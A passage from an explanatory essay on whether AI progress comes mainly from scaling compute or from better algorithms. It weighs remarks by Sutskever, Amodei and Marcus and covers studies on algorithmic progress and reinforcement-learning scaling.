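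He argued that companies had liked pretraining because it was a low-risk investment, since buying more compute and text was sure to give them a better model. But the supply of text is finite, and he believed that another hundredfold increase in scale would certainly make a difference but would not transform everything. Companies were now putting more compute into reinforcement learning instead, but he said he "wouldn't even call it scaling", because the more important question was whether they could find a better use for the compute.

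Sutskever's main worry was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He would expect a better career from a student who does well after only 100 hours. He suspected that developers make the problem worse by choosing training tasks that resemble the tests they want to do well on. This might explain why a model can win a programming contest but alternate between the same two bugs when asked to fix a program.

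Marcus, in *A trillion dollars is a terrible thing to waste*, took Sutskever's remarks to mean that scaling was flattening out and that AI needed new techniques. He was right only about the need for new techniques. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), Sutskever explained on 28 November that scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing. The Decoder describes this as walking back his comments, although Sutskever had told Patel much the same thing.

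*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more pessimistically that reinforcement learning uses compute less efficiently than pretraining and is becoming too expensive to scale. The philosopher Toby Ord had reached a similar conclusion a month earlier from OpenAI's charts for o1. By his reading, matching the improvement from 100 times as much test-time compute would have taken about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

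Amodei's comparison with GPT-1 and GPT-2 is the best answer to Sutskever's worry, since narrow training may produce narrow skills until developers broaden the training. Neither man gave figures that would let an outsider judge who is right. Sutskever admitted that his impression of how much companies spent on reinforcement learning came from Twitter posts. He also has a stake in the answer. His company has raised $3 billion, far less than its largest rivals, so it will do better if ideas matter more than compute.

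### Can anyone divide the credit?

A simple calculation shows why people want a single percentage. Suppose a model's performance depends on compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, compute grew about 1,600-fold, and at Epoch's rate of 3.0 a year, efficiency would have grown about 240-fold in five years. On a logarithmic scale, compute would then get 57% of the credit:

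log 1,600 / (log 1,600 + log 240) ≈ 0.57

This assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that the proportion varies with scale. They started from an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The improvements they tested by removing them from small models accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and improvements described in other research accounted for less than another tenfold.

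Most of the missing gain came from the transformer, the network design that Google introduced in 2017 and OpenAI used for every GPT model. Its advantage over the older design was slight in small networks and became large as compute grew. Researchers can't divide that gain between the algorithm and scale, because neither would have produced it alone.

The finding is more favorable to the strong hypothesis than it first appears. Gwern's version applies once engineers have a scalable architecture, and the transformer, the largest algorithmic gain in the study, was already three years old when OpenAI published GPT-3. That gain was therefore part of the hypothesis's starting point. But the study stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

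Another 2025 study, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* by Devvrit Khatri and colleagues, compared reinforcement learning methods using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Scores followed S-curves during training, and the early part of a run predicted its later results well, even for a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. Some changes to the method raised a model's maximum score, while others only helped it reach that maximum sooner.

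These results partly support both Amodei and Marcus. Reinforcement learning can scale predictably, as Amodei says, but each method had a limit that more compute would not remove. The study measured performance mainly on mathematics problems similar to those used in training, so it can't show whether the gains would spread to other work.

### Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

| Experiment | Result that would favour each view |
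|---|---|
| Give the same reasoning training to base models of very different sizes | DeepSeek's, if the larger models gain much more |
| Give one fixed method 100 times more reinforcement learning, then test the model on unrelated work | Amodei's, if scores continue to rise steadily; Marcus's and Sutskever's, if they level off until somebody changes the method |
| Pretrain a model far larger than GPT-4.5, with no reasoning training | The narrow strong hypothesis, if the model matches the best reasoning models |

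The pretraining experiment would be the hardest to interpret. Since 2024, people have put a lot of text written by reasoning models on the web, and DeepSeek has acknowledged that V3's pretraining text included pages with many answers generated by OpenAI's models. If a network learned to reason from such pages, part of its ability would come from reinforcement learning that somebody else had done. A fair test would need text from before o1's release in September 2024, but a much larger model would need far more text than GPT-4.5 did, and most of the good text from before that date may already be in use.
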